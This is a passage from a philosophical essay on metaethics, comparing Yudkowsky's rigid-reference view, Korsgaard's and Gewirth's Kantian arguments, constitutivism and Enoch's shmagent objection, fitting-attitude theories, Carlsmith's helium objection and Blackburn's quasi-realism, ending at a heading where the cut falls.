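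The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky avoided this result in a series of essays in 2008. On his view, words such as "good" and "right" refer *rigidly* to what we now value. An expression is rigid if it picks out the same thing whatever situation we use it to describe. "Eight" is rigid because it would still refer to eight if there were nine planets, whereas "the number of planets" would then refer to nine. Similarly, if "good" refers to things such as happiness, freedom and fairness, rather than to whatever people happen to value, then cruelty would still be bad in a world where everyone liked it. People there might call cruelty "good", but they would mean something else by the word.

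Yudkowsky imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses it because he knows he would then commit murder, and he doesn't want people to die. Knowing that he would be glad of the murders afterwards would not reassure him. Most of us think about such changes this way, and rigid reference explains why we are not confused when we do. It also allows the former Klansman to condemn what he did, since he is using "wrong" with the meaning it has for him now.

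But every other agent can say the same. People who love cruelty could use "good" to refer rigidly to causing pain, and say that cruelty would still be good even if everyone became kind. They would refuse a pill that made them gentle. An agent that wanted only paperclips could do the same. Each would be right in its own language, and none would contradict the others. Yudkowsky accepts this. He thinks the cruel people are not mistaken about what is good, because they are not trying to find out what is good in our sense. He also thinks it makes no sense to ask for a reason to be good that does not already appeal to something we care about.

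His answer means we don't have to approve of cruelty. Ruth can say that cruel people are bad, and that they would still be bad if she joined them. But she also wanted to say that they have a reason to stop, and she can't say that any more than Williams could. Anyone who thinks that cruel people are missing something will suspect that Yudkowsky has settled what our words mean without explaining what makes our values better than theirs.

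It is also unclear who "we" refers to. If "good" means what the speaker values, then Ruth and Sam are not disagreeing when she says that it would be good to clear the steps and he says that it wouldn't. If it means what human beings all value, Sam can be wrong, but he can reply that he cares about something else. "Good" also can't just mean what people currently think is good, because then a slaveholder in 1750 would have said something true when he called slavery good. Yudkowsky's standard therefore includes what we would come to value after learning more and hearing new arguments. This allows for moral progress, but if different people would reach different conclusions, or one person could reach several, "good" no longer refers to a single thing.

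## The Kantian view that valuing anything commits an agent to morality

Philosophers in Kant's tradition think Ruth can say more to cruel people than Yudkowsky allows. They agree with Sam that value depends on agents who value things, but argue that anyone who values anything at all is committed to morality. If this argument is right, Ruth can find a reason for cruel people to stop in what those people already value.

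Korsgaard thinks that anyone who values anything must value humanity. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kantians like her hold that even someone who started with Caligula's attitudes would have the same moral reasons as the rest of us. On this view, a fully coherent Caligula is impossible. Sebo (2009), in *What is Constructivism?*, notes that Korsgaard thinks a person could fail to value anything, though she doubts that anybody does. The argument would not apply to such a person, but it applies to Sam because he wants his car back.

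### Korsgaard's regress

A dog that wants a bone goes after it. A person can also notice that she wants something and ask whether the desire gives her a reason to act. Korsgaard thinks that the search for an answer leads back to the person's own value. In *Valuing Our Humanity* (Korsgaard 2021), she restates an argument that she first attributed to Kant in 1986. In outline, it runs:

1. When we choose to pursue an end, we take it to be good.
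2. Most of our ends are just things we want. They are not good in themselves, but become good because we choose them.
3. Our choice can make them good only if we ourselves have value.
4. So each of us must value our own humanity, by which Kant means the capacity to set ends through rational choice.
5. Other people have the same capacity, so each of us must value humanity in them too.

Nagel (1996), in *Universality and the Reflective Self*, questions the first step by asking why the reflective self has to decide anything when it could just observe what the unreflective self does. A woman on a diet, for example, may watch herself open the biscuit tin without deciding that a biscuit would be good. Korsgaard can reply that someone who only watches isn't acting in the full sense.

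Nagel also asks why we must decide on the basis of reasons, which apply generally. Korsgaard thinks that choosing for a reason means adopting a principle, but she accepts that the principle need not be moral. A person could adopt the principle of acting on whatever he wants at the moment, or of serving his own interests over his whole life. She needs the later steps of her argument to reach a principle that takes everybody into account.

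Realists reject the second step. Relief from toothache seems to be good already, which is why we choose it. Sam accepts the step but can stop there, saying that getting his car back matters because he wants it back, and that nothing further explains why. Korsgaard would ask whether that desire is a reason, since people often reject their own desires. Sam can answer that he tests each desire against his others, and that he can do this without asking whether he himself has value.

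Korsgaard has another argument for the fourth step. People act on identities they value, such as being a mother, a Catholic or a surgeon. A surgeon refuses to operate when drunk because of what being a surgeon means to her. A person could give up any one of these identities, but if she gave up all of them she would have no reason to do anything. Korsgaard argues that we need such identities because we are human, so anyone who treats them as a source of reasons must also value being human.

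But people can value what meets a need without valuing the need. A man who needs to follow some team to enjoy his weekends may love his team and regret that he needs one. Even if the argument works, Korsgaard does not claim that our identity as human beings always overrides our other identities. A mafioso would have to value humanity, but he might still have obligations as a mafioso, and she leaves open how to settle the conflict.

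### From conferring value to having it

Critics of the third step ask why someone who makes things valuable has to be valuable herself. A registrar, by comparison, can marry a couple without being married. Korsgaard no longer defends a general rule that whatever gives other things their value must have value itself.

Korsgaard now appeals to what it means to value a person. If Ruth helps Sam restore an old motorbike just because he cares about it, she shows that she values Sam. Korsgaard argues that we treat ourselves the same way. Sam thinks his projects are worth pursuing just because they are his, so he already values himself.

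This closes much of the gap, but only by making it very easy to count as valuing oneself. On Korsgaard's account, a man who thinks he is worthless still values himself if he does the crossword every morning, even though he has no self-respect in the usual sense. The account also fits some people badly. A woman who spends her life protecting whales does it for the whales, not because protecting them is her project. Korsgaard would say that the whales are valuable only because somebody values them, but that repeats the second step of the argument, which the woman may not accept.

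It is also unclear whether Sam values himself as a rational being, as a creature that can suffer, or just as Sam. Korsgaard uses the first two descriptions. She argues that when we choose things like food and freedom from pain, we value ourselves as beings for whom things can go well or badly. Other animals are such beings too, so she concludes, against Kant, that they are also ends in themselves. But Sam's behaviour fits the third description just as well, and valuing himself just as Sam does not commit him to valuing anyone else.

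### From my humanity to yours

Korsgaard answers that humanity gives us a standing and is not merely a property that we prize. A vain man can prize his own intelligence and do nothing for anyone else's. But if a woman says she may vote because she is a citizen, she can't deny that her neighbour, who is also a citizen, may vote too. Korsgaard thinks that when we treat our ends as good because we chose them, we claim a right, as rational beings, to decide what is good, so we must recognise the same right in all other rational beings. On her view, using force on people denies them this right, and deceiving them interferes with their use of it.

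The comparison works because a law already gives all citizens the vote. The woman relies on that law, so she has to accept what it implies for her neighbour. Korsgaard says that when we choose an end, we expect other people not to interfere, and to help us when we are in need. Many people do expect this, but Sam never claimed that anybody owed him a tow; he cleared the steps to get one. A man who bargains for what he wants and claims no rights is not inconsistent if he recognises none.

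Sam could even agree that everyone's humanity matters in the same way, and still have no reason to help. Perhaps each person's humanity gives them reasons to pursue their own ends. Two chess players, for example, each have a reason to win and can see that the other has one too, but neither has a reason to help the other. Korsgaard has conceded that consistency alone cannot force us to share one another's reasons.

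### Whether reasons are public

She therefore argues that reasons cannot be private, modelling her argument on Ludwig Wittgenstein's case against a private language. Suppose a man writes "S" in his diary whenever he has a certain sensation, which he could never describe to anyone. If he writes "S" today, there is no difference between his having the same sensation again and his merely feeling that he does. A word that nobody could misuse has no meaning, so any language must be possible in principle to share. Korsgaard thinks reasons work similarly. To call something a reason is to say that a person should act on it, and he must be able to go wrong by not doing so. If he can bind himself by a reason, he must be able to bind someone else in the same way.

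Her examples are more persuasive than this analogy. If someone calls your name in the street, you can walk on, but you will be ignoring them, and you will probably feel that you owe them an excuse. When a student asks to see a busy teacher, and they settle on three o'clock the next day, they seem to be working out together what to do. It would be odd to say that each was privately consulting his own interests and announcing the results until they happened to match.

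But Wittgenstein's argument shows at most that others must be able to understand our reasons, and a reason that everyone can understand need not be a reason for everyone. A chess player understands why her opponent wants to advance his rook, and that gives her a reason to stop him. Or suppose a burglar shouts through the letterbox that he needs you to unlock the door. You understand him as well as you would understand a friend. Korsgaard might say that he has given you a reason, which stronger reasons outweigh, but your understanding him doesn't establish that he has.

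Her best case is a man who is tormenting a stranger. The stranger asks, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" The man realises that he would resent it, not just dislike it, and would think that his tormentor ought to stop. If he thinks so because he is a person, he has to admit that he ought to stop too, since the stranger is also a person.

This is a good argument to use on most people, because nearly everyone resents cruelty to themselves. Sam might find it hard to answer if he has ever complained of being wronged. But it relies on the man's resentment, not just on his valuing something. A man who felt no resentment could say he would hate to be tormented and would fight back, but that his tormentor would have no reason to stop. Korsgaard thinks the argument never really fails this way, because anyone who hears the stranger's words as speech has already acknowledged that the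 stranger is someone. But a listener could acknowledge that without thinking he owes the stranger anything.

### Gewirth and what every agent needs

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth gave a similar argument in *Reason and Morality* (1978). He did not claim that choice confers value, but started from what agents need:

1. Anyone who acts for a purpose regards that purpose as good.
2. Nobody can act successfully without some freedom and well-being.
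3. So every agent must regard her own freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
4. So she must claim a right to them, which means that other people ought not to take them away.
5. She claims this right because she is an agent with purposes, so she must accept that all such agents have it.

The fourth step is the doubtful one. Suppose two shipwrecked sailors reach a plank that will support only one. Each needs the plank and wants the other to let go, but neither has to think that the other *ought* to let go. If one sailor did claim a right to the plank because he needed it, Gewirth could fairly reply that the other sailor needs it too. But a sailor can hold on without claiming any right to the plank, just as Sam can bargain for a tow without claiming a right to one.

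### Standards built into action

Korsgaard also argues that moral standards are part of what it is to act. Philosophers call this approach constitutivism because it tries to derive norms from what constitutes action.

Chess shows how an activity can have standards of its own. You are not playing chess unless you are trying to checkmate your opponent, and this aim makes some moves better than others. Someone who arranges the pieces in pretty patterns isn't playing chess at all, whereas a beginner who overlooks a threat to her queen is playing badly, since she has the aim and is failing to achieve it. Constitutivists need to allow for failures like hers, because if falling short of the standards of action meant not acting at all, nobody could act wrongly.

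Constitutivists disagree about the aim of action. Korsgaard thinks it is self-constitution. A person who acts makes himself into a single agent who stands behind what he does, rather than just giving in to a craving. She thinks he can do this only by following principles that he could will as laws, and that these include moral principles. J. David Velleman thinks the aim is self-understanding. A man who goes upstairs and forgets why will usually stop until he remembers, because people want their actions to make sense to them. On this view, reasons for an action are considerations that would make it intelligible.

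If either is right, there could be objective norms that avoid Mackie's objection. *Inescapability and the Analysis of Agency* explains that, for Velleman, the demands of practical reason belong to the practical point of view and not to the fabric of the world. But the choice of aim matters. A man who thinks of himself as cruel can make sense of his cruelty, so Velleman's aim alone does not seem to give him a reason to be kind. Korsgaard's aim would exclude more, but it is less clear that everyone who acts has it. It is also less clear that it leads to morality, since a gang leader who sticks to his plans seems as unified as anyone else.

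### The shmagent

Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, objects that no such aim can produce an unconditional ought. Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, explains the objection with a game of chess in a building that is about to collapse. Advancing your rook may be the correct move, but you should leave the building. The standards of chess give you reasons only if you have a reason to play. Similarly, Enoch imagines someone who accepts that he isn't an agent unless he aims at self-constitution, but is content to be a *shmagent*, who is very like an agent but lacks that aim. To persuade him to change, we would need to give him a reason to be an agent, and we can't get that reason from the aim he lacks.

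Constitutivists usually reply that agency is inescapable. Ferrero (2009) argues in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* that agency differs from chess in two ways. First, we exercise agency in everything we do intentionally, including playing chess. Second, we can't step outside agency to consider whether to be agents, as we can with chess, because weighing reasons is itself an exercise of agency. A shmagent who argues with us and asks for reasons is already exercising the agency he claims not to care about.

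When Ferrero calls agency inescapable, he allows that we can stop being agents, as we do whenever we fall asleep. Silverstein thinks the word "inescapable" is misleading for this reason. He can leave his office only by first doing something in it, such as standing up, but that does not make the office inescapable. An agent can sensibly ask whether to remain one, as when a patient considers a general anaesthetic or a soldier considers throwing himself on a grenade. Silverstein thinks the norms of agency can answer this question, and can even recommend that the soldier end his own agency. But he thinks questions about reasons make sense only from an agent's point of view, so there is no further question for a shmagent to ask.

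In *Shmagency Revisited* (2010), Enoch answers that he does not need a real shmagent, because he treats the skeptic as a way of describing a problem that we face ourselves. If a philosopher writes a paper arguing that writing papers corrupts the mind, she may be inconsistent, but other people who write papers still have to consider whether she is right. Enoch also denies that something has authority over us just because we can't avoid it. A man in free fall can't avoid falling, but it doesn't follow that he ought to fall.

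*Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* argues that the nature of agency could give agents reasons even if they had no reason to be agents. This is plausible, because people often have reasons from positions they had no reason to take up. A woman may have duties to her brother although she never had a reason to become his sister. But constitutivists still have to explain why an aim we can't help having gives us reasons rather than just being a compulsion. They could say that some further value makes the aim worth having. Leffler (2019), in *Rationality, Shmationality*, objects that it would then be unclear how much we ought to care about this value, and concludes that nobody has yet answered Enoch's objection. Appealing to a further value would also give up much of what made constitutivism attractive, which was that it needed no value from outside.

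The reply from inescapability also covers less than Korsgaard needs. Ferrero relies only on a general idea of agency as the capacity to act on reasons and to ask for and give them, and he does not try to derive particular norms from it. Sam clearly has this capacity, since he kept asking Ruth for reasons, but having it seems to imply very little morality. If agency also requires following principles that every rational being could accept, Sam may not be an agent, because he can argue well without following them. He may instead be the kind of shmagent that Enoch described.

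### Whether valuing has any content of its own

Street accepts something close to constitutivism about means and ends, but she denies that valuing as such commits anyone to valuing any particular thing. On her view, the nature of valuing is like the laws of logic, which determine what we can infer from our premises but do not supply them.

Even if we had to value something in particular, that might not commit us to morality. Sebo notes that Jean-Paul Sartre and Simone de Beauvoir held that anyone who values anything must value freedom, but he points out that valuing freedom is arguably compatible with lying, stealing and killing. Korsgaard's fourth step may have the same weakness. If Caligula values his own humanity just by treating his ends as worth pursuing, he can value it even while planning an execution.

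To decide between Street and Korsgaard, we need to know whether a fully informed Caligula who cares only about torture must contradict himself. Studying real people won't settle this. If every cruel person turned out to be confused, Street could say that they all had other values that conflicted with their cruelty. If some seemed consistent, Korsgaard could say that they had overlooked a contradiction. Imagining a coherent Caligula doesn't show that he is possible either, since someone might imagine finding the largest prime number, although there isn't one.

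But in the case of primes we can produce the contradiction, because Euclid showed that any finite list of primes leaves at least one out. Korsgaard needs to show that Caligula cannot value his own ends if he thinks other people's ends give him no reason to do anything. We doubt that Street's traveller to Rome means what she says if she sees no reason to fly, but we don't doubt that Caligula values torturing his victims when he says that their pain gives him no reason to stop. Unless Kantians can find a contradiction in what he says, Street's view seems more likely to be right, and Ruth's argument will work only on people who already resent being wronged or care about others in some other way.

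## The view that valuing answers to value

Street and Korsgaard disagree about what valuing commits a person to, but they agree that nothing would have value if nobody valued anything. Realists hold instead that we value friendship because it is worth valuing, and that we would be missing something if we stopped. They can support this view by pointing out that valuing a thing is more than wanting it.

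### Wanting and valuing

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, describes a mother who has a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. Neither sees anything good in what they want. The mother gives no value at all to drowning the child, rather than a small value that her other concerns outweigh.

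A person can disown a lasting desire in the same way. Watson imagines a man who thinks his sexual desires are the work of the devil and believes he loses nothing by abstaining. Watson contrasts him with someone who chooses celibacy because he expects it to be the most fulfilling life for him, and who believes he is giving up something good for something better.

A desire we disown may still give us a reason to satisfy it, since frustration is unpleasant. Watson points out that this is really a reason to get rid of the desire, and a tranquilliser or a cold shower might do that as well as satisfying it would. We don't think this way about what we value. A father who wants his sick daughter to recover would not accept a pill that stopped him wanting her to.

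The distinction raises a problem for the claim "this serves your utility function". Watson explains the distinction partly in terms of decision theory. On Hume's picture, reason calculates which act has the highest expected value but does not determine the value of each outcome. On Plato's picture, reason also judges what is worth having. If Sam's utility function records everything that motivates him, it will include urges to do things he sees no value in. If it records only what he values, he has to explain how valuing differs from wanting without appealing to the idea that some things are worth having.

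He could say that valuing something is just wanting to want it. The father wants to go on wanting his daughter's recovery, and the squash player would rather not want to hurt anyone. But this seems to leave something out, because a man might want to want a promotion only because his ambition would please his wife, while seeing no value in the promotion itself.

### What it takes to value something

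The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has given a fuller account. As Kubala (2017), in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, sets it out, a person who values something for its own sake meets four conditions:

1. She believes that it is good, valuable or worthy.
2. She is liable to feel various emotions about it, depending on what happens to it.
3. She experiences these emotions as appropriate.
4. She treats certain facts about it as reasons for acting.

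An opera lover, for example, thinks opera is worth going to. She is disappointed when bad weather cancels a performance, thinks the disappointment makes sense, and counts the announcement of a new production as a reason to keep an evening free. Love for a person has the same structure. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* discusses Elizabeth Anderson's example of loving parents, who feel proud when their children achieve something and alarmed when their children are in danger.

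Believing that something is valuable is not enough for valuing it. Someone can be convinced that the Icelandic sagas are valuable and never feel any interest in them. This isn't irrational, because we can judge any number of things to be valuable but have time and feeling for only some of them. Still, the value a person recognises in something she doesn't value herself might depend on somebody else valuing it.

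Kubala argues that believing something is valuable isn't necessary for valuing it either. His character Rafael thinks that following football is a waste of time. While spending a summer in Munich during the 2008 European championship, he starts watching matches in pubs, and he is frustrated when Spain scores against Germany in the final. He thinks his frustration is appropriate and isn't ashamed of it, but he still denies that following football is a worthy pursuit. Perhaps he values only the excitement of the crowds, and we could test this by seeing whether he keeps watching when the tournament is over. Kubala doubts that every case can be explained this way. A person can be attached to a particular trashy television show, and feel that its cancellation would merit sadness, without being able to name anything good about it.

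If we insisted that Rafael must believe, deep down, that football is valuable, our only evidence would be his emotions and behaviour, which the other three conditions already describe.

Kubala says the cancellation of a television show can seem to merit sadness simply because we are emotionally vulnerable to it, and he seems right. This explanation is harder to accept for the things people care about most. If a mother said that her baby's death would merit grief only because she happened to be vulnerable to it, we would think she had described her love wrongly, because she thinks the baby is worth grieving for.

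### From valuing to value

Realists can build an argument on cases like the mother's:

1. When we value something, it seems to us to be worth valuing.
2. So if it isn't worth valuing, we are mistaken.
3. So being valuable is not the same as being valued.

Suppose a man devotes thirty years to his firm and concludes after he retires that it wasn't worth it. He thinks he was wrong all along, not just that his tastes have changed, as a person's taste for olives might. If valuing the firm had been enough to make it valuable, he could not have been wrong.

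This is a good argument against the view that anything a person values is valuable just because he values it, but few subjectivists hold that view. Street can say that the man was mistaken because his devotion to the firm conflicted with deeper values he already had, such as his love for his children. Realists need a further argument against theories like hers, and Moore's open question doesn't clearly provide one. We can ask whether what fits our deepest values is good, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* reports the objection that every successful definition looks uninformative, so this is a poor reason to reject any particular one.

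It also isn't clear that valuing something involves seeing it as *objectively* worth valuing. The mother thinks her baby is worth grieving for, but she need not have an opinion about whether this would still be true if nobody cared about babies. A subjectivist can therefore accept everything she feels as correct and give his own account of why it is.

Even if valuing does present things as objectively good, it may be that none of them are. A man who fears ghosts experiences an old house as haunted. His fear would be mistaken if there were no ghosts, but his experience doesn't show that there are any. An error theorist can agree with the realist that valuing presents things as objectively good, and hold that it is always mistaken because nothing is objectively good.

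The realist may answer that how things seem to us is some evidence of how they are. In *Feeling Values*, Hammond (2019) argues that certain emotional experiences are perceptions of value and can justify our moral beliefs. This fits the way emotions change as we learn more. A father who sees a stranger cutting his daughter with a knife is horrified, but his horror fades when he realises that the stranger is a surgeon. His horror was a response to something, but the skeptic can say that it was a response to danger, which is an ordinary fact, and that natural selection would have made fathers fear danger to their children whether or not it was objectively bad.

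### What value could be

If value doesn't come from our valuing things, realists need to give some account of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore’s Moral Philosophy*, Moore held that goodness is simple and that nobody can analyse it, least of all in non-moral terms. But he suggested a way to find out which things have it. As *How Final and Non‑Final Valuing Differ* explains, his isolation test is to consider whether a thing would have value if it existed alone in the universe. Money fails the test, since there would be nothing to buy. Moore imagined a beautiful world and an ugly one, neither of which anybody would ever see, and thought it better that the beautiful one should exist.

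Many people agree with him about the two worlds, but this doesn't establish that beauty has value independently of us. The test removes all observers from the imagined worlds, but the person comparing them is still an observer with tastes. A subjectivist can say that she prefers the beautiful world because she likes beauty and wants more of it to exist, even where no one could enjoy it. The test can also miss things that people value for their own sake. Someone may treasure a wedding ring for its own sake because it is a token of their marriage, but a ring alone in the universe would not be a token of anyone's marriage.

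Moore's view also leaves it mysterious why goodness should matter to us. If goodness is one more property that things have, like being magnetic, we can ask why anybody should want the things that have it. T. M. Scanlon avoids this problem by denying that goodness itself gives us reasons. On his view, to call a friendship valuable is to say that its other features, such as the happiness it brings, give us reasons to treat it in certain ways. Philosophers call this the buck-passing account, because it passes the job of providing reasons from the friendship's value to those other features. The reasons vary with the thing valued. A valuable piece of music gives us reason to listen to it, while a valuable friendship gives us reason to be loyal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, Scanlon thinks that understanding a thing's value often includes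 knowing *how* to value it.

Parfit also thought that facts about things give us reasons to want them, which he called object-given reasons. Kantymir (2016), in *Varieties of Objectivity*, illustrates Parfit's view with the fact that smoking is likely to shorten our lives. Sam would say that this gives a reason to stop only to people who want a long life. Parfit thought that it gives everyone a reason to avoid smoking, even people who don't care how long they live, just as the nature of agony gives everyone a reason to want to avoid it. He compared such truths to the proofs mathematicians discover, rather than the characters novelists make up.

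### Fitting attitudes and the demon

Scanlon's account belongs to a family of theories that explain value in terms of the attitudes that things merit. Franz Brentano proposed one in 1889, calling a thing good if it is correct to love it, and A. C. Ewing developed another in the 1940s. On these theories, a person is admirable if it is fitting to admire her.

This view explains value by referring to attitudes, as Sam's does, but the relevant attitude is the one a thing *merits*, which may be one that nobody has. A hero merits admiration even if no one ever hears of her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes these theories as a middle ground between Moore's view and subjectivism. They can turn into subjectivism if we explain "fitting" in terms of what people would feel under certain conditions, such as being fully informed. If we don't, we are left with an objective fact about what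 merits what.

The old question about the gods comes up again among realists. Is friendship valuable because it merits being valued, or does it merit being valued because it is valuable? Common sense seems to favour the latter. According to *The Strike of the Demon* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen 2004), W. D. Ross objected to the fitting-attitude view, arguing that goodness can't consist in being worthy of admiration because goodness is what we admire things for. Ewing replied that we admire things for their ordinary features. This seems right. Someone asked why she admires a firefighter will mention the burning stairs and the child he carried out, and "because he is good" would add little. But Ross and Ewing both thought that the firefighter merits admiration whether or not Sam feels any, so their dispute doesn't help Sam.

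A more serious problem is that we can have reasons to value something that have nothing to do with its merit. Suppose a demon will inflict terrible suffering on everyone unless you admire him. You have an excellent reason to admire him, but he isn't admirable. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson give a more everyday example, in which a rich and generous friend will stop giving you things if he suspects you of envy. That is a good reason not to envy him, but it doesn't make his possessions any less enviable. So we can't say that a thing is valuable whenever there is reason to value it, and we have to specify which reasons count.

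One possible answer, in Parfit's terms, is that the demon's threat gives you a *state-given* reason to admire him, because it concerns the benefits of admiring him, while a hero's courage gives you an *object-given* reason to admire her. Some philosophers say instead that the threat isn't a reason to admire the demon, only a reason to want to admire him and to try to bring that about.

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen think Parfit's distinction is of limited help, because the demon's readiness to punish people who don't admire him is also a fact about the demon. They find it more promising to require that a reason both justify the attitude and be what the attitude is based on. You would admire a hero *for* her courage, but you wouldn't admire the demon for his threat, so the threat doesn't count. This works in most cases, but it fails if the demon demands that you admire him for making that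 very threat. The threat then both justifies your admiration and is what you are to admire him for, yet he still isn't admirable.

In *Fittingness First*, McHugh and Way recommend treating fittingness as basic rather than defining it in terms of reasons. On this view, admiration doesn't fit the demon, however useful it would be. This is the right result, but it leaves us with a basic normative relation that no one can explain further, as Moore left us with goodness. Sam can ask what it is for an attitude to fit, apart from our inclination to say it does.

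But the demon is also a problem for Sam. If serving his utility function were the only standard for his attitudes, the threat would be as good a reason for admiration as courage is, and he plainly sees a difference. His best reply is that "admirable" describes what people like him admire when nobody is paying or threatening them. This explains the demon case, but people can be wrong about who is admirable even without a bribe or threat, and Sam has to explain those mistakes by some further fact about what they would admire on reflection.

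### Values that depend on practices

Realists can accept that some valuable things would not be valuable in a universe without people. Joseph Raz argued in *The Practice of Value* that many values, such as those of opera and chess, exist only because social practices have created or sustained them. Once a practice exists, individuals can be wrong about what is good in it. A beginner who takes a blunder for a brilliant sacrifice is mistaken, and the great games are no worse because someone finds all chess tedious. So a value can depend on what people have done and cared about without depending on whether a particular person cares about it.

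Appetite produces a similar dependence. As Watson notes, we would not value the pleasure of eating if we never got hungry. But hunger is not a judgment that eating is good, and people who enjoy a meal can still ask whether it was worth having.

Raz's view makes realism about many values much less strange, but it is harder to use against Sam. He has compared morality to chess from the beginning, and he can agree that some games are objectively better than others while denying that he has any reason to play. There are also practices we wish nobody had started, such as bear-baiting, which had its own standards for judging one contest better than another. To say that excellence in chess is worth something and excellence in bear-baiting isn't, we need a standard that neither practice created.

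### The helium objection

If value doesn't depend on us, it may seem that anything could turn out to be valuable. Carlsmith (2020), in *Alienation and meta-ethics*, asks whether we might discover that we ought to make as much helium as possible, or eat a prime number of bricks every other Tuesday. Suppose we had seen the proof and understood everything there was to understand, but still didn't care about helium. Aliens who did care might be appalled that we were wasting our time on love and games. Some of us might start making helium because it was the right thing to do, without ever seeing the point.

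The objection is that realism seems to allow what you ought to do to remain completely alien to you, however well you understand it. Even if this is unlikely, the possibility makes it hard to see why you should care about such an "ought".

Some realists answer that anyone who fully understood what is valuable would care about it. If helium is good and we feel nothing for it, we haven't yet understood what is good about it. Carlsmith finds this the most appealing kind of realism. To see why, suppose you wake up in a cage in Hell, and the guards tell you that your punishment is just and that you mustn't try to escape. You can't see that you deserve it. But if full understanding always leads people to accept what is right, you can at least be sure that your wisest self would agree with what you ought to do, whether that is to submit or escape.

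Nobody has a good account of how this would work. Facts usually give us new concerns only if they connect with concerns we already have. Learning that a bridge is unsafe changes the plans of a traveller who wants to live, but it's hard to see how learning a fact about helium could create an interest in helium from nothing. Williams raised the same question about deliberation. The view also suggests that all intelligent creatures who understood enough would come to care about the same things. The coherent Caligula seems to be a counterexample, unless he has failed to understand something.

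Other realists accept that a person could understand everything and remain unmoved. Chappell does so in *Ruling out Helium-Maximizing* (2021), but denies that helium could therefore turn out to be the ultimate good. He argues that basic truths about value, like those of arithmetic, could not have been different, and that we already know that pain is bad and that helium is not the ultimate good. He also thinks realism explains better than subjectivism why maximising helium would be wrong, which is that people matter and helium doesn't. He thinks "I could never care that much about helium" is a worse explanation, because someone might care about nothing else, even after ideal reflection, and we want to say that he would be mistaken. To say so, we have to allow that what a person would care about can differ from what matters.

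Chappell adds that even people with roughly the right values should expect some surprises. Prioritarians think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off. A philosopher might be nearly certain she would reject this view however long she thought about it, and still give it some chance of being true. If the truth were whatever she would accept on ideal reflection, there would be no room for this doubt.

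I think this last point is good, and it captures a kind of modesty that subjectivists find hard to explain. But Chappell's reply can rule out helium only if we already have moral knowledge, which is what Street's dilemma calls into question. The fool could claim to know, just as confidently, that helium matters and people don't.

The reply also doesn't tell the fool why he should care about people. An externalist can only say that he ought to, and that his indifference is a defect he ought to repair. We can test this answer on ourselves. If we became certain that helium was the highest good, then by the same reasoning we would have to regard our love for our children as a defect, at least where it got in the way, and perhaps take a pill to weaken it. Most of us would refuse the pill, as Gandhi refused his. The realist can say that we would refuse because we can't really imagine being certain.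 Carlsmith himself allows that the case may be confused, since any discovery that could prove helium was good would probably help us see something good about it.

Subjectivists can face the problem of alienation too. A comment on *Alienation and meta-ethics* points out that what you should do might depend on your present values, while a full understanding would change those values. Suppose a young man cares most about avenging his brother, but would stop caring about it if he understood more about how his brother died. On a theory that considers only his present values, he may have most reason to take a revenge that he would find repellent if he understood more. To avoid this, subjectivists have to appeal to the values he would have on reflection, which may seem alien to him now.

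### Explaining value and feeling together

David Wiggins and John McDowell think that for many values, neither the value nor the feeling comes first, and we have to explain them together. One example is the question of whether we laugh at a joke because it is funny or it is funny because we laugh. We can hardly explain what "funny" means without mentioning amusement. But we can't define amusement as whatever makes us laugh, since tickling and laughing gas do that too. The obvious way to pick it out is as the response we have to what we find funny.

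McDowell compares values to colours. We can't say what it is for a tomato to be red without mentioning how it looks to people, but the tomato is still red in a dark cupboard. He adds that values differ from colours because a red thing tends to cause a certain experience, while a dangerous thing merits the fear it causes. We can therefore criticise and improve our responses. As their sense of humour develops, people learn to enjoy subtler jokes, become ashamed of having laughed at cruel ones, and notice things about jokes that they had missed.

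This account is circular. According to Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, Wiggins accepts the circle and thinks that we still learn something by going round it, because it takes us through our feelings. When Ewing defined the good as what it is right to admire, Ludwig Wittgenstein complained that he had squeezed three vague concepts together like lumps of mud, which makes only a soft ball of mud. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reply that it is informative to learn that the three concepts have to fit together.

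The account is convincing about humour and describes well how people come to appreciate things. But a cruel person can cultivate his sensibility too. The coherent Caligula might learn to notice ever finer differences between kinds of agony, and his delight would fit the features he delights in as well as our amusement fits our jokes. McDowell would say that agony merits horror, not delight. He can say this only from within a sensibility like ours, and he doesn't think it could be said from anywhere else. So Ruth may tell Caligula that he is blind to something, as we might tell a man with no sense of humour, but she has no neutral way to prove that he is the one who is blind.

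### Quasi-realism

The expressivist Simon Blackburn calls his view quasi-realism because he wants to show that people whose moral claims express only attitudes are still entitled to talk as realists do. One example is the claim that kicking dogs for fun would be wrong even if we all approved of it. Blackburn treats this as an ordinary moral claim, although it sounds like a statement of realism. A woman who makes it is imagining a world in which everyone approves of kicking dogs, and she condemns that world with the feelings she has now. She objects to the dogs' pain, which would be just as great if everyone approved, so her objection is just as strong.

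Blackburn extends this to talk of objectivity. Bloomfield explains in *Archimedeanism and Why Metaethics Matters* that Blackburn thinks "slavery is wrong", "slavery is objectively wrong" and "slavery is truly, factually, really wrong" all mean the same thing and differ only in their "emotional temperature".

This lets Blackburn give different answers to two questions that are easy to confuse. He says the victim's suffering makes cruelty wrong, and that our attitudes have nothing to do with it. But when he explains why people call things wrong, he appeals to their attitudes and what those attitudes do for them. He thus agrees with Ruth about what makes cruelty wrong without positing anything Sam would find mysterious. He also avoids a problem for Yudkowsky's theory, which implies that people with different values may only be talking about different things. For Blackburn, Ruth and Sam disagree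 because their attitudes conflict.

Bloomfield objects that Blackburn is not entitled to treat all these questions as moral ones. Blackburn's claim that all questions about ethics are really questions within ethics doesn't itself seem to tell anyone how to live. It also seems that he could not equate "wrong" with "objectively wrong" unless he had already decided that there is no more substantial kind of objectivity. The objection has some force. Realists do mean something extra by "objectively", even if they find it hard to say what, and Blackburn must either deny that they mean anything extra or say that what they mean is false. But he can do this and keep his treatment of what most people say, because someone who insists that slavery is objectively wrong is usually arguing about slavery.

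### Street's charge and Blackburn's answer

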